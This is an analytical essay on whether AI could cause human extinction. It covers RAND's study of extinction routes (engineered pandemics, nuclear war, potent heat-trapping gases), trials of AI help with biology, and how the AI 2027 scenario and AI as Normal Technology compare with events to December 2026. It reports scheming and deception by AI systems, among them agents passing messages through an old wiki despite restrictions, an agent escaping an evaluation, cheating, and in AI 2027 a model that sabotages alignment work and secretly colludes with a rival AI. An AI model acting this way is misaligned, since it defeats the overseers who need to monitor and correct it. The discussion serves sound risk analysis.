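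The third route was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Carbon dioxide itself would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of the industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. In passages that The Sociable quotes, the team calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but admits it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

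Vermeer concludes, without giving a probability, that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve but that it is "not absurd" to say it could happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and Vermeer's team doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers.

### Killing everyone and killing very many

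In a world of 8.2 billion people, a death rate of 99.99 percent would leave 820,000 alive. Leaving only 4,000 would take a death rate of about 99.99995 percent. The last survivors are also the hardest to reach, because they live on remote islands or in polar stations, or have isolated themselves after seeing what happened to everyone else. A pathogen that kills everyone it infects can still miss them. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, a global catastrophe would end in extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and left the survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

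Even if 820,000 people survived, humanity might not recover. If the survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about a hundred people left, many of whom could not farm. Vermeer's team acknowledges that such a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They also point out that an attacker could combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against places where people had survived a pandemic. Their separate findings on the three routes therefore understate what a determined attacker could do by combining them.

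A pandemic that killed one person in ten would cause about 820 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War, but it would not refute RAND's hypothesis, because other people would survive to rebuild. Their survival would make no difference to those who died, but it would matter enormously to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but have no realistic way to regain influence over their future. They argue that each of these outcomes needs its own evidence. Proof that AI could cause severe disruption would not show that it could cause extinction.

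The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such threats, thinks RAND looked at the wrong task. Its reply, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI would need to take control first and could kill people later, by any means and at any speed. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. This is a good objection to measuring danger only by how many people a weapon kills. But Germany had already invaded with a large army, so the low death toll does not mean that taking control required little force, and an AI would have to acquire the equivalent of that army.

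### What an AI would need

RAND's team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. They concluded that an attempt would fail if any of these were missing.

The first requirement, that the AI aims to cause extinction, conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's account, in which people die as a side effect of some other aim. RAND is probably right that the routes it studied require intent, since secretly making hundreds of megatons of dangerous gases would have to be deliberate. But the study did not cover a machine economy that took over the planet's land and energy for its own purposes. The aim of causing extinction could also come from a person whom the AI obeys.

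AI appears unable to take control of nuclear weapons for now. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, published in September 2026, relies on RAND's finding that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear use, because command systems have strict safeguards. This could change if governments put AI into the decision chain or if an AI gained unauthorised access. An AI might not need access to the weapons, because false data or disinformation could persuade the people in charge that they had to strike. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* describes six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear systems could make escalation more likely. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, RAND also considers deception and unauthorised control serious risks, and discounts them only as causes of extinction.

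An AI could also gain physical reach through robots. In a separate paper, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it expects the robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. On concealment, Vermeer notes that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception in AI. The shortcuts left out of written explanations in Google's training run are a mild example, but hiding a chemical industry would be much harder.

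Today's AI is furthest from meeting the last requirement because, as Pinker pointed out, it depends on people. In RAND's pandemic scenario, the deaths would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure the AI runs on before it could find the remaining survivors. One of the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues argued more generally that superintelligence will arrive before machines can sustain themselves, so an AI that wrecked civilisation would stop working while some people lived on. This dependence protects much less against a catastrophe short of extinction, because an AI that misjudged its dependence, or a person who did not care about it, could still start a pandemic.

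### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

The best test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks working without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless substitute. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

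The trial found no significant benefit, but it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI got further through most of the procedures. An analysis devised after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

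Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology tests than in the trial. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. One explanation for the difference is that the trial also required tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work.

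Bad advice also explains part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In one task, the original results suggested that 56 participants with AI had chosen suitable materials and 12 had succeeded, a rate of 21 percent. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among them was 41 percent. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. But the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now.

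Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' lack of lab experience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. But Active Site gave its participants an equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Anthropic's own assessment is more worrying than the trial. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The distinction matters because RAND's pandemic scenario depends on newly designed pathogens.

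Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, with specialists, some of whom worked on viruses that infect bacteria, and Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Zvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the higher threshold but complains that nobody knows what score would cross it. Unless a number is fixed in advance, a series of modest improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without triggering a decision.

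*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which people asked AI for worrying kinds of help. In one, a person affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the person tried less restricted models. The article's title overstates the evidence, because vaccine research often uses the same methods and Anthropic stressed how hard it is to judge intent. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, and the present danger is that AI makes such work easier for people.

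### Whether AI would prevent as many disasters as it causes

The argument that AI could "destroy humanity" becomes more plausible if the phrase is changed to "save humanity", according to a July 2026 article in Persuasion. An AI that can help design a virus can also help design a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one. It might also help people deflect an asteroid, limit climate change or prevent mass starvation after supply chains collapse. Holding AI back could therefore leave humanity more exposed to such threats.

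This is a serious objection to counting only the risks that AI adds. How much risk AI could offset depends on the size of the other risks, and the natural ones seem small. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 0.1 percent per century, they would have had only about a 5 percent chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is probably lower. The estimate is rough, because only a species that survived could make it. But if it is roughly right, protection from every asteroid and volcano would not make up for even a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI this century.

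The case for an offset is much stronger for disasters that people cause, and for those that kill millions without ending the species. But an attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, while defenders have to identify the disease, test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI can design a candidate vaccine quickly without shortening all the later steps. Defence may therefore lag behind attack even if both sides have equally good models.

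Governments can improve those odds by preparing before an attack. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can also give trusted scientists more access than the public, instead of banning a capability or giving it to everyone. These restrictions can also hinder useful research. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 still passes questions about virology and molecular design to another model, which makes it unavailable for some drug development.

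### The argument from evolution

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema magazine, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that the idea of extinction by AI depends on dubious assumptions about evolution and technology. They argue that more intelligent species do not naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. In their view AI does none of these things, since people supply its resources and control its growth. They add that a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people and try to preserve them.

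Their essay is old for AI research, but its main argument does not depend on how good the models were in 2023, because it assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives. The argument works well against anyone who infers extinction from intelligence alone, but their own example also points to a danger. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction. Plants needed neither intelligence nor hostility to do that, and RAND's heating scenario works in much the same way.

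An AI's dependence on people would also give humanity only limited protection. An AI that needed power stations would need the people who run them, who are a small fraction of the world's eight billion people. It could also keep those people alive on its own terms, as farmers do with the cattle they depend on.

Richards and colleagues also compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They are right that an infinite harm would outweigh every other concern, however unlikely it was. But the case for taking extinction seriously does not depend on treating the harm as infinite. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. The disagreement is about which probability is closer to the truth.

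RAND's researchers expect people to get warnings before the danger becomes real, because a fully automated economy would take a long time to build and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. The study's requirements for extinction suggest which warning signs to watch for: AI in nuclear command, robots that can maintain power stations, and models that can replace rare weapons experts. Vermeer would not stop AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over such an uncertain threat. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would save lives even if no AI ever tried to harm anyone.

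## Two forecasts of April 2025 compared with events

RAND's team expects a long build-up before machines could run an economy without people. Two forecasts published twelve days apart in April 2025 disagree about how long that will take. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to unfold.

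The scenario gives dates on nearly every page, so it has had many chances to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor gave few dates, and twenty months of events cannot refute a claim about decades. A simple count of hits and misses would therefore unfairly favor Narayanan and Kapoor.

### A scenario with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. The team started from the present and wrote the scenario a few months at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They based their guesses partly on trend lines and interviews with experts. They had no particular ending in mind the first time, but the one they reached was grim, so they wrote a second branch to show how things could go better.

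The forecaster Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledged in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that all this detail makes the story less likely to come true than a vague one. But a specific story gives people a hypothesis to examine. The method may also make a story's timeline too short. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking one month and a 40 percent chance of taking three. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time gets a story that lasts ten months. The average is eighteen months, and the chance that all ten steps take one month each is about 0.6 percent.

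The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models:

- Mid-2025: companies advertise agents as personal assistants. The agents impress in demonstrations and bungle real errands, while specialised coding agents begin to save programmers hours or even days.
- Early 2026: AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster.
- Mid-2026: China's leaders pull the country's AI research into one national effort.
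- Late 2026: AI takes some jobs, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.
- Early 2027: a new model triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and Chinese spies steal it. In March its successor becomes a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies.
- September 2027: a model that is better than any human at AI research produces a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is misaligned, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment.
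- October 2027: a whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

The ending depends on that committee's vote. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The suspect model then designs a successor that is loyal to itself, wins people's trust by being useful, and later makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. People enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a luxurious basic income before the AI turns on them in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers cut the model's copies off from their shared memory, catch them telling contradictory lies, and replace the model with a weaker one whose reasoning they can read. This ending is more hopeful, but a small group of executives and officials gains vast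 power, and the authors stress that they do not recommend this branch.

### The likeliest year and the halfway date

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror among the outlets that wrongly implied the AI Futures Project was confident about 2027. The confusion comes partly from mixing up two summaries of a forecast, which the post defines. The modal year is the year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median is the date by which it has a 50 percent chance of having arrived.

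The modal year of a forecast can be far from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 80 percent chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the old date because revising a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The scenario was therefore faster than both medians when it was published, and a newspaper that compares 2027 with a later median will overstate how much the forecasters have pushed back their dates.

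The team also lengthened its timelines during 2025, then later shortened them. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

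A "normal" technology can still have large effects. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that AI may be a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolutions, and that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. Mounk replied, reasonably, that something on the scale of electricity still feels abnormal. But he also remembered a 2017 meeting with somebody now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed to a green field and promised that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

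Their forecast depends on a distinction between methods, applications and adoption. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, a code editor that uses one is an application, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when people and organisations rearrange what they do around the technology.

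The stages move at different speeds because each depends on something different. Researchers can test a new method in a data centre within days. A product has to work reliably for customers who do unexpected things, and its makers discover many of the failures only once it is in use. Adoption requires people to learn new habits. Adaptation requires changes by firms, regulators and courts. This stage took decades with electricity because factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory floor.

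The same distinction explains why Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to large numbers of users. Their 2025 essay cites a survey that found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

Faster invention therefore helps less than it seems to. If a method takes two years to develop, a product three and adaptation ten, an AI that invents the method overnight cuts the total from fifteen years to thirteen. To shorten it much further, AI would have to speed up the later stages too. AI 2027 predicts that it would. In its account of 2028, governments waive bureaucratic rules in special economic zones, and the AI directs human builders through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Even in this scenario, new medicines move slowly through the American drug regulator.

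The argument about diffusion does not cover the developments most important to *AI 2027*. Most of the scenario's decisive events in 2027 happen inside one company, which invents the model and is also its first and heaviest user. An AI developer can use its own agents to write code without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Slow diffusion could therefore hold back the economy of 2028 without doing much to stop an intelligence explosion in 2027. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that AI research has bottlenecks of its own.

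### Why they call superintelligence incoherent

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. Like Pinker, they object to treating intelligence as one quantity, and they add that the usual picture compares a machine with an unaided human brain. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters for control, and that people owe most of their power to tools and institutions. A person in 2026 has much the same brain as a person 10,000 years ago but far more power. Since people will also have AI as a tool, they argue, the right comparison is between an AI and people who are using AI.

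This led them to two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that both tasks involve so much irreducible uncertainty or resistance that extra intelligence stops improving performance beyond some point.

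This is a sound objection to careless talk, but it is weaker against the usual definition of superintelligence, because one can compare an AI with the best humans task by task without assuming that intelligence is one quantity. An AI also adds to people's abilities only if they can direct it, so the comparison with AI-assisted people assumes part of what the two sides dispute.

The AI Futures Project replied at length for the scenario's side in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six claims, including that diffusion will be slow, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can control a powerful AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubted that the debate would ever converge. In September 2025, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find because each position belongs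 to a whole worldview. They asked why they should state their own if it is "almost tautological", and answered that the rival worldview looks just as obvious to the people who hold it.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, based on the predictions with numbers. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so takeoff would begin in late 2027.

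That figure depends on how one averages. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent across the individual predictions. To their credit, the authors preferred the lower number, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and they did not want those to dominate the result. Second Thoughts, an outside critic, found that AI's boost to research productivity had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario implied, and that the 65 percent mostly reflected test scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, which was 80 percent of the predicted level at the time of grading, had since exceeded the prediction.

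The graders thought most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. Agents were unreliable and struggled to find wide use in 2025, while coding agents took off. They found a possible counterexample to their claim that chatbots would no longer misbehave as wildly as in 2023 and 2024: xAI's Grok called itself MechaHitler. They had also imagined that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the gap was roughly zero to two months.

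One reader of the grading pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about alignment this way, because there is no measurement yet of whether a system is aligned. This matters a great deal because misalignment causes the deaths in the scenario. A forecast can be right about coding, revenue and chips for two years without adding much support for its predictions about the goals AI systems will have.

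By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Most of the wrong predictions were about people. China's leaders had not, as far as the team could tell, merged the country's AI projects. The survey the team used to track public concern about AI showed no increase, which they called their biggest predictive error, though they suspect they picked the wrong survey. They also concede that they had predicted the leading company would be protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders, when Anthropic and OpenAI were not even secure against their own AI agents.

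On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. The term means, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The main reason for the change was an outside estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast.

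The scenario's worst score in February was on how much AI helps research, but in November this became its most striking success. The two results measure somewhat different things, the productivity of research work and the overall pace of progress. Even so, people who dismissed the scenario in the spring because research had not sped up now have good reason to take it more seriously.

The same evidence also counts against the team's forecasting model. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 percent. In February, Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, and nine months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027. The team is right to revise its forecasts when the evidence changes, and it does so publicly, with numbers. But a forecast that has moved by several years in nine months could move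 again, particularly when much of the latest shift rests on one estimate whose plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The proviso also makes the new forecast harder to score, because if companies slow down and the milestone isn't reached in 2027, nobody will know whether it would have been reached without the slowdown.

### The two forecasts against December 2026

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Verdict |
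|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: agents bungle errands but save programmers hours or days | 2025 | Much as described | Right |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster | Early 2026 | Well behind in February, ahead of the scenario by November | Late, then early |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: AI progress has speed limits | None | Research at Anthropic sped up, partly thanks to AI | Weaker than in 2025, not refuted |
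| *AI 2027*: AI is only a little worse than the best human hackers | Early 2027 | OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026 | On course |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: slower progress in abilities such as hacking | None | Cyber ability rose faster than its authors expected | Wrong, as they concede |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: AI will not clearly beat trained teams at forecasting events | None | Critics dispute it | Unsettled |
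| *AI as Normal Technology*: nor at persuading people against their own interests | None | Critics dispute it, but a fair test is difficult | Unsettled |
| *AI 2027*: superhuman political persuasion | November 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| *AI 2027*: fast growth in AI companies' revenue | 2025–26 | Behind at first, then ahead | Right |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: economic transformation takes decades | Decades | Over a billion users, but use is not the same as reorganisation | Too early |
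| *AI 2027*: one company leads by three to nine months | Late 2025 | A lead of zero to two months | Wrong |
| *AI as Normal Technology*: companies take basic precautions | None | OpenAI left out known safeguards | Wrong, as its authors concede |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Wrong so far |
| *AI 2027*: China's best models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index, perhaps more | Roughly right |

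*AI 2027* has predicted model capabilities more accurately than the behaviour of governments and the public. Its remaining claims for 2027 to 2030 depend heavily on that behaviour, since they include espionage, an arms build-up, a treaty and politicians who follow an AI's advice.

Persuasion is the hardest row to judge. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, challenges the essay's predictions on forecasting and persuasion but partly concedes the essay's point about labour. To refute what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about persuasion, a critic would have to show that a chatbot can talk people into acting against their own interests, which is much harder than showing that it can shift their opinions about a tax. *AI 2027* has no clear success on persuasion either. Second Thoughts quotes one of the scenario's authors admitting that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". The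 author replied that the remark was about *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote four years before *AI 2027*.

Some of the disagreement about coding comes from jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For programming jobs whose results are easy to check, the horizon is now around 20 times longer than on a standard set of tasks, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. On ordinary work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on the standard set. The same model can therefore manage tasks 40 to 60 times longer when checking is easy than when the work is typical. Someone who mostly sees the easy-to-check tasks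 is more likely to think *AI 2027* is coming true than someone who manages an ordinary office.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed their own record in an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents. They also said they had given too little weight to jaggedness, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

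The point about development weakens the original framework more than its place in a list of corrections might suggest. Diffusion protects people by giving them time between the invention of an ability and its wide use. An agent that escapes from a test can do harm before the company has sold it to anyone, so people don't get that time. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and the essay treats it mainly as a security failure that known control methods would have prevented.

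Jaggedness also causes a different problem, because a model can become a dangerous hacker while it remains a mediocre office worker. If abilities rose together, a model good enough to hack a company would also have many ordinary uses, and society would have noticed it coming. Models are also likely to improve quickly at hacking, because an attempt to get into a computer either works or doesn't, and training can reward the attempts that work.

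Narayanan and Kapoor say that much of their framework has held up. They are proudest of what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. The agents of 2026 were bad at concealing what they did, the incidents became widely known, and the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change as a result, and accept that this is a test of their framework.

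The incidents fit that hypothesis, but they support it less strongly than they seem to. Clumsy agents are the ones that get caught, so known incidents would mostly involve them even if subtler agents existed. *AI 2027* also includes visible warning signs before anything terrible happens. Researchers catch the model in September 2027, and newspapers print the story in October. In the race ending, people respond badly to those signs. The two forecasts hardly differ on this evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's open question about whether companies change their behaviour matters more than the claim they consider confirmed.

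Narayanan and Kapoor also remain sceptical about AI as a researcher. *At a glance*, an index of their writing, lists an August 2026 essay under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which draws on two case studies. The estimate that changed the AI Futures Project's mind came out three months later. The essay's claim and the estimate can both be true, since agents that cannot carry out a research project alone may still greatly speed up the people who can. But the "yet" in the title leaves open that agents may later do such research themselves.

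### A paper that found no conditions for catastrophe

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 paper, challenged both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It divided their argument into a chain of steps that goes back to Good and Bostrom. It found in the record so far no sustained self-improvement by AI, no autonomous strategic awareness, and no misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix.

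That was a fair description of 2025 but a poor test of *AI 2027*, which didn't forecast a superhuman coder before March 2027 and predicted no catastrophe by December 2025. The paper's finding does count against claims that the catastrophe had already begun or that existing chatbots were enough to cause it.

Of the three conditions, self-improvement has changed the most over the following year. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and speeds up their research, but people still direct the work, so the process has begun but is not yet self-sustaining. There are also traces of strategic behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, which requires some understanding of their situation, but they did it to complete the task at hand and did not hide it well. There is plenty of evidence of ordinary misalignment but none of the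 lethal kind. Rival models cheat at widely different rates, which suggests that cheating can be reduced. In December 2026, it would still be accurate to write that no one has observed the full set of conditions, but no longer that all three are missing.

### Events that would tell the forecasts apart

Many events that people treat as evidence for one forecast over the other do not distinguish between them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in AI as Normal Technology surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told the essay's new admirers that they might have misunderstood its thesis. The thesis concerns how technology spreads, so the quality of a single model neither confirms nor refutes it. Unemployment is also a poor guide for now. By October 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage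 point in a year and economists still argue about the effects.

The two forecasts disagree most clearly about what happens when AI can do nearly all of AI research. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply, with superintelligence about a year or two later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers will run into limits that more intelligence does not remove, such as the time and computing power that experiments need, or the need to learn from real use. It would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view if a company replaced its human researchers with AI and then spent three years improving its models at the old pace, or if a company could replace its researchers but kept them because they were still useful. A year in which models went from matching top experts to far outclassing them in most fields, including fields where results are hard to check, would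 be very hard to reconcile with that view.

The two forecasts also differ on accidents. On the continuity hypothesis, the next incidents should be somewhat worse than those of 2026, and people should still detect them early. In *AI 2027*, the visible problems fade as models get better at concealing them, while the hidden problem grows. A long period without visible incidents would therefore be weak evidence by itself. An investigation that uncovered months of successful concealment would strongly support the scenario, as would a case in which the AI systems a company used as monitors had hidden the misconduct of the system they were monitoring. If independent auditors with full access kept looking and found only clumsy cheating in increasingly capable models, that would support the normal view.

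The two forecasts also differ on control. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that people can keep capable agents in check from outside, by limiting what the agents can reach and watching what they do, if companies invest enough in it. They think an extra dollar spent on this is more likely to help than one spent on alignment. "AI 2027" expects weaker monitors to fail against a much stronger model, so it calls for alignment too. Companies could test this well before a disaster by instructing a strong model to evade a weaker monitor and measuring whether the monitor falls further behind with each generation.

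Good news would do little to show whether catastrophe is coming. In the race ending, the AI behaves well through 2028 and 2029 because it wants to be sure of winning, and people who predicted disaster are mocked. Someone living through those years would see the same cures, wealth and peace that the optimists promise. Events could not refute this part of the scenario before the predicted catastrophe, unless researchers become able to examine a model's aims directly. The case for it therefore has to rest on the general argument about what training produces, since two more years of accurate predictions about coding would not establish it.

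## Mathematical proofs and the speed of AI research

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on an intelligence explosion, which begins when AI takes over AI research. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, and some people took this as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. Days after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Common Dreams interpreted the post as a reaction to the proof. It also quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming".

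A proof cannot settle that dispute. For an explosion to happen, AI has to be good at hard research, it has to speed up AI research in particular, and each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. By December 2026 there was overwhelming evidence that AI is good at some hard research, and fairly good evidence that it speeds up AI research. Nobody has yet observed each improvement bringing the next one sooner, so that part is extrapolation.

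### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century of running nonstop.

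Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted papers on the same kind of problem, the breakdown of fluid equations, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If OpenAI did take up their method, its proof is still correct but shows less about AI, because carrying out somebody else's plan is easier than thinking of one.

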